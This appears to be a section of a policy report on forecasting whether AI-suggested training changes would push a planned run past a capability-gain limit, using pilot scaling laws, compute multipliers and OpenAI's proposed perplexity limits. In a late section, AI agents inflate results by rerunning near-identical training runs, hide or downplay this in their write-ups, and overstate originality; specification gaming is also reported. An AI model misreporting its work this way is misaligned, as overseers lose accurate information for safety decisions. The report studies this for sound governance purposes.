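The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the public index has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The two indices give o1 almost the same score, and if their scales are otherwise similar, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of frontier progress.

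GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A gain threshold needs an upper bound because it is meant to catch models that turn out too strong. If an AI system suggested a better reinforcement learning method and the developer left pretraining unchanged, the forecast loss would stay the same.

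The figures come from a period when post-training produced most of OpenAI's progress. By thezvi's reading of the company's data, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. Loss may therefore explain more of the progress in newer models.

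Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the effect across many developers, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its raw model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved.

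A loss-to-score curve therefore goes out of date. A forecast using a curve fitted to models from a year earlier would be about 7 points too low on average, even if the assessor predicted the loss perfectly. The assessor can add those points back, but that assumes post-training will keep improving at the same pace. Ivanov is also unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

### Forecasting the effect of reinforcement learning

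To close this gap, a developer would have to forecast reinforcement learning as well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced a training recipe named ScaleRL, showed that results can follow a regular curve. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate the model approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The study held 1,000 problems out of training and measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem.

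A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), compared this curve with a simpler one in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the existing data very well. Extrapolations to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and for the average score, but varied more in coding and planning, where training is noisier. According to the study, the ceiling usually appears only late in training, beyond most developers' budgets.

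An invented example shows why forecasting across a factor of two in compute is much easier than across a factor of ten. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, has a ceiling of 70, and is now halfway between them, at 45. With B equal to 1, the S-shaped curve predicts 53 per cent after a doubling of compute. A simple curve with the same slope at the halfway point predicts 54, so it is hard to tell the two apart from early measurements. With ten times the compute, the predictions are 65 and 74 per cent. With a hundred times, the S-shaped curve predicts just under 70 per cent and the simple curve an impossible 103.

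The ceiling also complicates a limit stated in effective compute. If a new method only moves C_mid, the model learns faster, and a compute multiplier describes the gain well. But if the method raises the ceiling from 70 to 80 per cent, the old method could not reach 75 per cent with any amount of compute, so the multiplier at that score is infinite even if the practical improvement is modest.

A more basic problem for a forecast test is that curves like these extend reinforcement learning on a raw model that already exists, but before pretraining the developer has only its pilots. It can post-train the pilots and fit a curve to each, but it must then guess how the curve's start, ceiling and speed will change for a raw model trained with 100 times as much compute. The held-out problems in the ScaleRL study also resembled the training problems, so a good forecast on them is little evidence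 about unrelated tasks.

### From existing models' scores to future ones

Outsiders rarely know a frontier model's loss or compute, but they can see release dates and scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to forecast the best available score on a benchmark. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve.

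The team tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used release date to predict a composite of other benchmark scores, then used that composite to predict the target benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points. A method that used Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, came second at 9.5 points. Predicting the score directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are little evidence of how well the methods forecast over a year or more.

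These methods extend the trend that existing models follow, and that trend can change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress at the top of the ECI sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year on the index, compared with 14 points a year for the frontier since reasoning models arrived. A forecast of the frontier at the slower rate would have been 16 points too low after two years.

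A trend also contains no information about a particular run. An assessor can use it to estimate roughly how good the best models will be next spring, which helps in setting a baseline, but not to estimate what one AI-suggested training method adds.

### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to predict January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench of research engineering tasks in machine learning. The team made one forecast for weak elicitation, which used a simple set of tools, and another for strong elicitation, which was based on the best published scores. For RE-Bench, they had data only for weak elicitation.

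| Benchmark | Forecast, weak elicitation | Forecast, strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.73 | none |

On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI reported 74.9 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The forecast for strong elicitation was therefore about 6 points too high. The forecast for weak elicitation looks much too low, although the developers probably used stronger elicitation. On Cybench, Anthropic reported 76.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about 10 points above the higher forecast, but the model had ten attempts at each challenge.

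Errors of 6 and 10 points are close to what one would expect from the method's earlier tests. That is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead, through a period when reasoning models changed how developers trained their systems. Errors this large would still be too big for the invented example, where the baseline and the limit are 8 points apart.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to judge because it was so uncertain. The team expected agents to match the expert score around December 2026, but its 95 per cent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide would be compatible with nearly any decision about a planned training run.

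Elicitation made a larger difference than any of these errors. With the team's simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the SWE-Bench Verified problems, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2 per cent. A developer and an assessor could therefore disagree by almost 30 points about an existing model. They need to agree on the tools, the number of attempts and the budget for each task before they forecast a planned model's score.

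## Testing an AI-suggested change in pilot runs

The scaling law in the invented example describes only the old method. An AI-suggested change could alter any of the law's three constants, and pilots with the old method can't show which. To forecast the planned run, the developer also has to train pilots with the change and measure how the gain changes with model size.

### Calculating the multiplier at each size

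The developer trains each pilot twice, with and without the change, on the same data and with the same compute. It then works out how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's loss. In the invented example, the old method's curve gives

old compute = (0.80 / (L − 1.70))^10

where L is the new method's loss, and the power of 10 is 1 divided by the exponent, 0.10. If the new method reaches a loss of 2.160 with 100 units, the old method would need about 250 units to do the same, so the multiplier at that size is 2.5.

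The comparison is fair only if both methods are tuned equally well. If an AI agent spends two days tuning the new method while the old one keeps last year's settings, part of the measured gain comes from the tuning. Each method also needs its own best ratio of data to parameters. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes this point about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their best ratio of text to active parameters is very different from that of ordinary models, so a comparison at one fixed ratio understates their gain.

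If the old and new methods have the same floor, a short formula gives the multiplier at any amount of compute C. With constants A and a for the old method, and A′ and a′ for the new one, it is

multiplier = (A/A′)^(1/a) × C^(a′/a − 1)

The first factor is the same at every size. In the invented example, a change that cuts A by 6.7 per cent and leaves the exponent alone has a multiplier of 2 everywhere. The second factor grows with compute if the change raises the exponent, and shrinks if the change lowers it. Four changes with invented multipliers show the possible patterns:

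| Run | Constant | Growing | Shrinking | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 units | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 units | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 units (planned size) | 2.0 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

A multiplier below 1 means the change does harm. A developer who tested the reversing change only on the two smaller pilots would discard it, even though it would exceed the limit of three at full size.

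### A gain that passes the limit between the pilots and the full run

The running example uses the growing pattern, and all its numbers are invented. The AI-suggested method raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.12 and leaves the other constants unchanged, so its multiplier is C^0.2.

| Run | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2.500 | 2.500 | 1.0 |
| 10 units | 2.335 | 2.307 | 1.6 |
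| 100 units | 2.205 | 2.160 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 units (optional pilot) | 2.101 | 2.049 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 units (planned size) | 2.018 | 1.965 | 6.3 |

The three original pilots are all under the limit, and the full run is at more than twice the limit. An assessor who applied the largest pilot's multiplier to the full run would expect a multiplier of 2.5 and let the run pass. The multiplier reaches 3 at about 243 units, between the largest pilot and the planned size.

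The assessor should plot the compute multipliers rather than the losses, because a plot of the losses would make the gain seem to level off. The new method's lead in loss is 0.044 in the 100-unit pilot and 0.054 at full size. But the old method's curve is flatter at full size, so it needs much more compute for each further reduction in loss. On logarithmic scales, the multipliers in this example form a straight line, rising by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

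A rule also has to specify which method's run is the starting point. The table starts from the new method's run and gives how much more compute the old method would need to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the old method's run and calculates how much less the new method would need. By that definition the multiplier at full size is 4.6, because the new method could match the old method's 10,000-unit run with about 2,150 units. The two definitions agree only when the multiplier is the same at every scale. Both results exceed three here, but in a closer case the choice of definition could decide whether a run passes.

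The forecast of 6.3 also assumes that the old and new methods share a floor. Suppose chance raises the new method's loss in the 100-unit pilot by 0.005. If the developer keeps the floor at 1.70 and refits the new method's curve, the forecast multiplier drops to 5.2. If the developer fits a separate floor for the new method, the forecast drops to about 3, right at the limit, and an error of the same size in the other direction would raise it to about 15.

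### What small pilots can decide

Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two positions for the normalization layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The original design, post-norm, places them after each block, and pre-norm places them before it. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, whose advantage is clearest in deep models that are expensive to train.

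The team trained hundreds of models of each design, with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They fitted curves to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Pre-norm was ahead over the range they tested. When they extrapolated beyond that range, pre-norm stayed ahead if the curves for the two designs shared a floor, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each curve had its own. Both fits predicted the results at the largest size about equally well, so the team could not tell from the pilot runs which fit to trust.

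The team still preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and led where the curves were most reliable. That is enough to justify choosing a design, but a gain threshold also requires an estimate of the lead at full size. An assessor in this position could only report two multipliers, one assuming a shared floor and the other assuming separate floors.

Other evidence shows when small runs can at least identify the better option. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models that other researchers had trained on 25 different datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model (60 to 750 million parameters) also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters. They call the share of pairs for which this held "decision accuracy".

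Decision accuracy differed between benchmarks, largely because their signal-to-noise ratios differed. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and the noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints, both relative to the average score. The ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. On one science test, noise made the scores of models with 1 billion parameters vary by up to 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints. Developers can reduce the problem by averaging several checkpoints or by measuring perplexity instead of the share of correct answers.

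These results concern datasets rather than training methods, and they only cover models up to 1 billion parameters. Applying a gain threshold also requires knowing the size of the gain, which a correct ranking doesn't provide. In the running example, new methods with multipliers of 2.5 and 6.3 would both rank above the old method, but only the first would be within the limit.

### How past improvements behaved at larger scales

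Researchers disagree about how often multipliers grow. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted models of progress to data on past language models. They considered versions in which better methods changed the scaling exponents, but left this effect out of their main results because the estimated changes were so small. They estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

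Gundlach and colleagues looked for that gain in controlled experiments. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of 2, and all of them together were worth less than a factor of 10. Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

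Much of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as compute grows. The team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large run of 2023, the team estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

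Another change of this kind was the move from the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to the 2022 rule. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula in which the gain from this change is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of about 1.8 at 10²¹, 7 at 10²³ and more than 40 at 10²⁵. Pilots that stopped at 10¹⁹ operations would have missed the gain. The formula assumes that the 2022 scaling law is exactly right, so the figure for 10²⁵ is rough.

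The exponents also suggest that most changes have steadier multipliers than the invented one in the running example, though a few multipliers could grow even faster. When the team replaced four modern components of the transformer with older ones, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. If the floor stays the same, a difference that small raises the multiplier by a factor of 1.2 over a 100-fold increase in compute. The invented change raises it by a factor of 2.5, and the difference between LSTMs and transformers raises it by a factor of 6.

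A gain that grows with scale may still be predictable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations worked best at scale. A critic in its LessWrong discussion replies that researchers first developed the three largest advances in that analysis at tiny scale, and that careful scaling analysis might have predicted their benefits.

The LSTM experiment partly supports the critic, since the gap widened from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within a range of very small models. A developer with a good ladder would have seen that the gain was growing, but predicting its eventual size was much harder. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, their estimate of the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, around a central estimate of 3,360-fold.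 They were extrapolating by a factor of about a million in compute. The running example extrapolates by a factor of only 100, so the same variation would give a multiplier between 5.0 and 7.9, over the limit in either case.

Growing multipliers also make measured progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, if the mixture-of-experts design has a constant multiplier of 2. An old baseline can therefore make a developer seem to be making new discoveries when it is only scaling up old ones.

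The multiplier of 2 may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7 times with 10²² operations and 20 times with 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. The gain from filtering training data seems to shrink with compute. One study found that filtering helps at small scale but that, with enough compute, developers do best without any.

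There is less evidence on post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning works poorly or not at all below a certain scale, in which case small pilots could show no gain from a method that would greatly help a large model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, although its training compute is growing no faster than before. That is evidence against an extreme compute bottleneck, but it doesn't settle how much current progress depends on scale, because the company could still be relying on methods that work only at the scale it has already reached.

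### Improvements that AI systems have found

Several of the best-known improvements by AI systems are faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's calculations on a chip. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives TTT-Discover and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as examples. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, TTT-Discover beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent on a kernel for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Expert kernel engineers found its strategy similar to that of the best human solutions, but better executed.

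Such changes are easy to forecast. A faster kernel performs essentially the same calculation, so the model learns as much per operation as before, and the developer can measure the speed-up by timing a few steps at full size. In the running example, the kernel's multiplier would be 1, because the run would still use 10²⁵ operations and only finish sooner. If the limit were set in chip-hours, the same kernel would count as a gain.

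Changes to training itself are harder to forecast. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four recent records are credited to a person and an AI system together. Two came from improved kernels. For another, a system named Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started the model on shorter texts. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

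METR judged none of the four AI-assisted records to be deep, but found them similar to recent human ones. The public information also omits failed attempts, the amount of compute used and how much the people directed the work. The contest's best example of transfer to larger models is a human invention, the Muon optimizer, which was later used to train two large models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Muon shows that a discovery on a tiny model can still be useful on a large one, but not that the multiplier stays the same.

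Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tested transfer more directly in 2026 with an agent called autoresearch. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent spent about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, trying roughly 700 changes and keeping about 20 that lowered the loss on held-out text. The gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

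If a developer increases a network's width and training data in proportion, doubling the number of layers takes about 64 times as much compute. The changes may therefore have kept working across a range of compute not much smaller than the 100-fold gap in the running example. However, together they reduced the time by a factor of only 1.12, or about 0.6 per cent for each change. We also can't tell from the total for one larger model whether the multiplier was growing or shrinking.

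More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that Sol mostly adapted the recipe used for its own post-training. This saved two researchers perhaps two weeks of work. This kind of AI assistance speeds up research without adding a new method, so the developer can forecast the result from experience with the existing recipe.

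A developer also has to check how an agent achieved its score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an experiment in which three models were asked to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Claude Fable 5 set a new record, but the study also found specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

The OpenRSI Index, which is still a preview, may provide a more relevant test for large training runs. In one of its tasks, an AI agent tries to improve the Marin project's pretraining recipe on a series of models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Each attempt uses about 18,400 H100 GPU-hours, and the index compares the agent's recipe with the human one it started from.

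### Asking AI agents to invent a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. AI agents had to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 was trained on the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

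Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, the part of the method that fell within the task's rules achieved only 15 per cent. This drop matters for compute multipliers too, because a method that looks good per training step can lose much of its advantage once the assessor includes the extra time or compute each step takes.

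Both agents overstated their results. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented existing ideas as more original than they were. A developer that took the multiplier from such a write-up could forecast a gain that doesn't exist, so developers need to repeat the pilots themselves.

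Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did not match the paper's result either, which suggests that agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them. The test covers only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

### Whether AI origin makes a change harder to predict

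The formula for the multiplier doesn't depend on who proposed the change. At any given model size, a learning-rate schedule has the same effect whether a person or an AI system suggested it. Any difference in how well human and AI discoveries carry over to larger models would therefore have to come from the way AI systems search. None of the cases above measures such a difference.

An obvious difference is the number of attempts. A large search produces lucky results even if the agent reports everything honestly. Suppose an agent tries 700 useless changes on the 1-unit pilot in the running example, and the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.005 (invented numbers). The luckiest change will seem to lower the loss by about 0.016, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2. The best 20 will have an average apparent multiplier of about 1.15, and multiplying those 20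 gains together gives about 17. The true multiplier in a fresh run with all 20 changes would be 1.

The developer can remove most of this bias by testing the selected changes again with new random seeds. Retesting 20 changes on the smallest pilot would use 20 units, or 0.2 per cent of the planned run's compute. The changes found by Karpathy's agent also worked on a larger model, which is a tougher test than new seeds alone.

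Genuine gains can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got a factor of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only 7.9. With a similar shortfall, two changes with multipliers of 2 each would together reach about 2.5 instead of 4, which is under the limit of three. The developer can't test every combination, since 20 changes allow more than a million. But it can train a model with all the changes at each pilot size and calculate one multiplier for the full set. Extra runs that leave out one change at a time would show which ones matter most.

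Luck and overlap both make small-scale gains look larger than they are, so a forecast that ignored them would tend to block runs that are within the limit. If the multiplier grows with compute, small pilots understate the gain, and the forecast can let through a run that exceeds the limit. This is the more serious error for a gain threshold, and detecting it requires pilots of different sizes because repeating small ones doesn't reveal it.

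Pilot size also affects which changes an agent finds. An agent that searches on small models keeps changes that help them and discards those that would help only large models, such as the reversing change in the invented table. Its search is therefore less likely to produce a jump at full size than one would expect from its number of successes. Giving agents larger pilots weakens this protection against jumps because, as Forethought argues, improvements that depend on scale become easier to notice as experiments grow.

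An explanation of why a change works can help an assessor judge whether the gain will last. A theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm improves the signals that guide learning at the start of training, which gave researchers a reason to trust it beyond the sizes they had tested. An AI system can also supply an explanation, but in Epoch AI's test the agents gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did little. The developer can check the explanation by removing the supposed mechanism from a pilot run and seeing whether the gain disappears.

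## Deciding whether a training run may begin

After the pilots, the developer in the running example has used only about 2 per cent of the planned run's compute, so the assessor can still permit the run, permit it with conditions, or refuse it. The forecast must provide different information for each decision.

| Decision | What the forecast has to provide |
|---|---|
| Permit | A gain below the limit, even at the top of the interval |
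| Permit up to a compute cap | The gain at every size up to the planned one |
| Require a larger pilot | Explanations that all fit the pilots but lead to different decisions |
| Leave the change out | A forecast for the old method and, if the AI suggested several changes, the gain from each |
| Hold until safeguards exist | The model's likely abilities, because a multiplier doesn't show what the safeguards must withstand |
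| Refuse | A gain above the limit under every reasonable fit, with no smaller or altered run that would comply |

### One set of pilots, two forecasts

The numbers in the running example are invented. The new method's multipliers were 1.0, 1.6 and 2.5 in the pilots of 1, 10 and 100 units. An assessor who assumes that the multiplier stays constant above 100 units forecasts 2.5 for the full run, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.6 to 3.9, so the chance that the run exceeds the limit of three is about 25 per cent. An assessor who extends the trend forecasts 6.3. With the same relative spread, the interval is 4.0 to 9.8 and the chance of exceeding the limit is above 99 per cent.

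Using a constant multiplier in this case means assuming that the gain stops growing exactly where the pilots end, so it isn't a neutral choice. An assessor should want a specific reason to expect a growing gain to level off.

The 99 per cent figure is also too confident, because it rests on the assumption that both methods have the same loss floor. If each method has its own floor, a small error in one pilot could move the forecast to about 3 or about 15.

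A further pilot at a tenth of full compute can distinguish between the two forecasts. With 1,000 units, the new method will reach a loss of 2.066 if the multiplier is constant, or 2.049 if the trend continues and the multiplier reaches 4.0. The difference of 0.017 is more than three times the 0.005 by which repeated runs vary, so one pilot would probably show which forecast is right, and a repeat would make that conclusion fairly safe. The result could also fall between the two, for example at a multiplier of 3.2. Growth would then have slowed, but another increase of the same proportion would still bring the multiplier to 4.1 for the full run.

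This pilot could break the limit, because a multiplier of 4.0 is above three. But its effective compute would be only 4,000 units, less than half of what the old method would have at full size. A gain threshold therefore needs an exemption for pilots, or developers could not run the experiments that the forecast test depends on.

### Shrinking the run or dropping the change

Whether a compute cap is useful depends on the baseline. If the baseline is always the old method trained with the same compute as the run, the new method reaches the limit at 243 units on the extended trend. A model trained with that much compute would have a loss of 2.114, much worse than the 2.018 that the old method reaches with 10,000 units, so the developer would do better to drop the AI-suggested change and train at full size.

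Suppose the baseline stays fixed at 10,000 units with the old method. The developer can use the new method until the loss falls to 1.985, which takes about 5,400 units, and get the strongest model the limit allows with roughly half the planned compute. That figure is a central estimate, so a cautious assessor would set the cap lower or have the developer check the loss during the run.

Leaving the change out is easier to forecast, because the old method's curve already exists, but harder to verify. The assessor needs access to the training code, and if an AI agent contributed 20 small changes over several months, somebody has to find all of them. The developer may also prefer to remove only enough changes to bring the total below three. Because gains overlap, it would have to measure the new total by running pilots with the reduced set, instead of dividing the old total by the gains it removed.

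### Who has to prove what

A rule can put the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the run stays within the limit, or on the assessor, who must show that it doesn't. Suppose the standard is 95 per cent confidence. The interval in the example extends from the central forecast by a factor of 1.56 in each direction, so the developer would need a central forecast below 1.9 to meet the standard, and the assessor would need one above 4.7. If the forecast falls between those values, neither can meet the standard, and the outcome depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

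The forecast of 2.5 lies in that range, so the run would go ahead if the assessor had to prove a breach, but not if the developer had to prove compliance. The forecast of 6.3 is above the range, so the run would not go ahead in either case.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence a developer collects. A developer has a reason to run a larger pilot if it must prove compliance, and to keep its pilots small if it benefits from doubt. For example, if the 1,000-unit pilot showed a multiplier of 2.5 and narrowed the spread to a factor of 1.2, the top of the interval would be 3.0 and the run would just pass. The developer also controls the code, data and chips, so it seems better placed to carry the burden, with an outsider checking the work.

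### What the errors cost

A false alarm blocks a run that would have stayed within the limit, and a miss permits one that exceeds it. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the chance of exceeding the limit, permitting the run has the lower expected cost when

p < F / (F + M)

At a 25 per cent chance, the assessor should permit the run only if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. At the trend forecast's 99.7 per cent, the assessor should permit it only if a false alarm is more than 300 times as bad as a miss. Giving the two forecasts equal weight yields 62 per cent, and the assessor should then permit the run only if a false alarm is worse than a miss.

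The loss from a false alarm depends on the decision. Refusing the run deprives the developer of the whole model. Leaving out a change worth 2.5 times loses only the difference between two models, and requiring a pilot uses a tenth of the compute and adds some delay. This is a good reason to try the conditional decisions before a refusal. The harm from a miss depends partly on whether an after-training test catches the model before staff rely on it. A developer deciding alone will tend to set F too high and M too low, because it bears the loss from most false alarms, while other people could bear much of the harm from a miss.

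### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

No developer is known to apply a forecast test like the invented one. The closest current case is a proposal that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes its main paragraph. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In the terms used above, this is a hold until safeguards exist. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After meeting the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

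*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99 on OpenAI's log-perplexity scale, GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. At that level, a 1 per cent forecast error would be about 0.007, a third of the width of that range. Pachocki did not set the first limit, and several OpenAI employees told critics that this was not yet a specific proposal.

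The proposal limits the level of ability rather than the gain, and Pachocki wants the measure to apply however automated the research is, so an assessor would need neither a baseline nor evidence that AI contributed. In the running example, a limit at a loss of 1.985 would permit the run if the multiplier is constant, which gives a forecast loss of 1.991, and block it if the trend continues, which gives 1.965. The limit would also block a run that used the old method with more than three times the compute, which a threshold on gains would not block.

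A limit on loss also covers efficiency gains that a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

Comparing different companies' models by loss per token takes some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference.

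Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind for open models and measured them on text newer than their training data. The main result was nearly the same for code, web pages and a mixture. That is reassuring because OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones.

### What a limit on loss would miss or encourage

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but raised three objections (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

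Ivanov's estimate for open models implies that such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, provided the result also holds for the leading closed models. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, and post-training might speed up. Ivanov adds that halving the pace would be better than not slowing it at all, and could even be the right amount of slowing.

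Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily game the measure by changing the training in a way that worsens the loss without making the model worse. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, gives an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss is infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

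That trick would be obvious, but a subtler one may be enough. In the running example, the developer would only have to raise the new method's loss from 1.965 to 1.985, or 1 per cent, to get under the limit. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities the developer had hidden. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to use an unusual tokenizer, and either could change the loss.

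In the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible metrics are easier to game than perplexity, unless a developer deliberately sabotages the result on a particular dataset. Both could be right, because a metric that is hard to distort by accident can still be easy to sabotage. A limit on loss therefore needs an auditor with access to the code, and Pachocki did not name one.

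The third objection is that a limit only on pretraining will lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, and reports evidence that flawed ones helped cause some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers can measure the first two only on a trained model, so adding them would make part of the proposal an after-training test.

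### Methods that pile up during a hold

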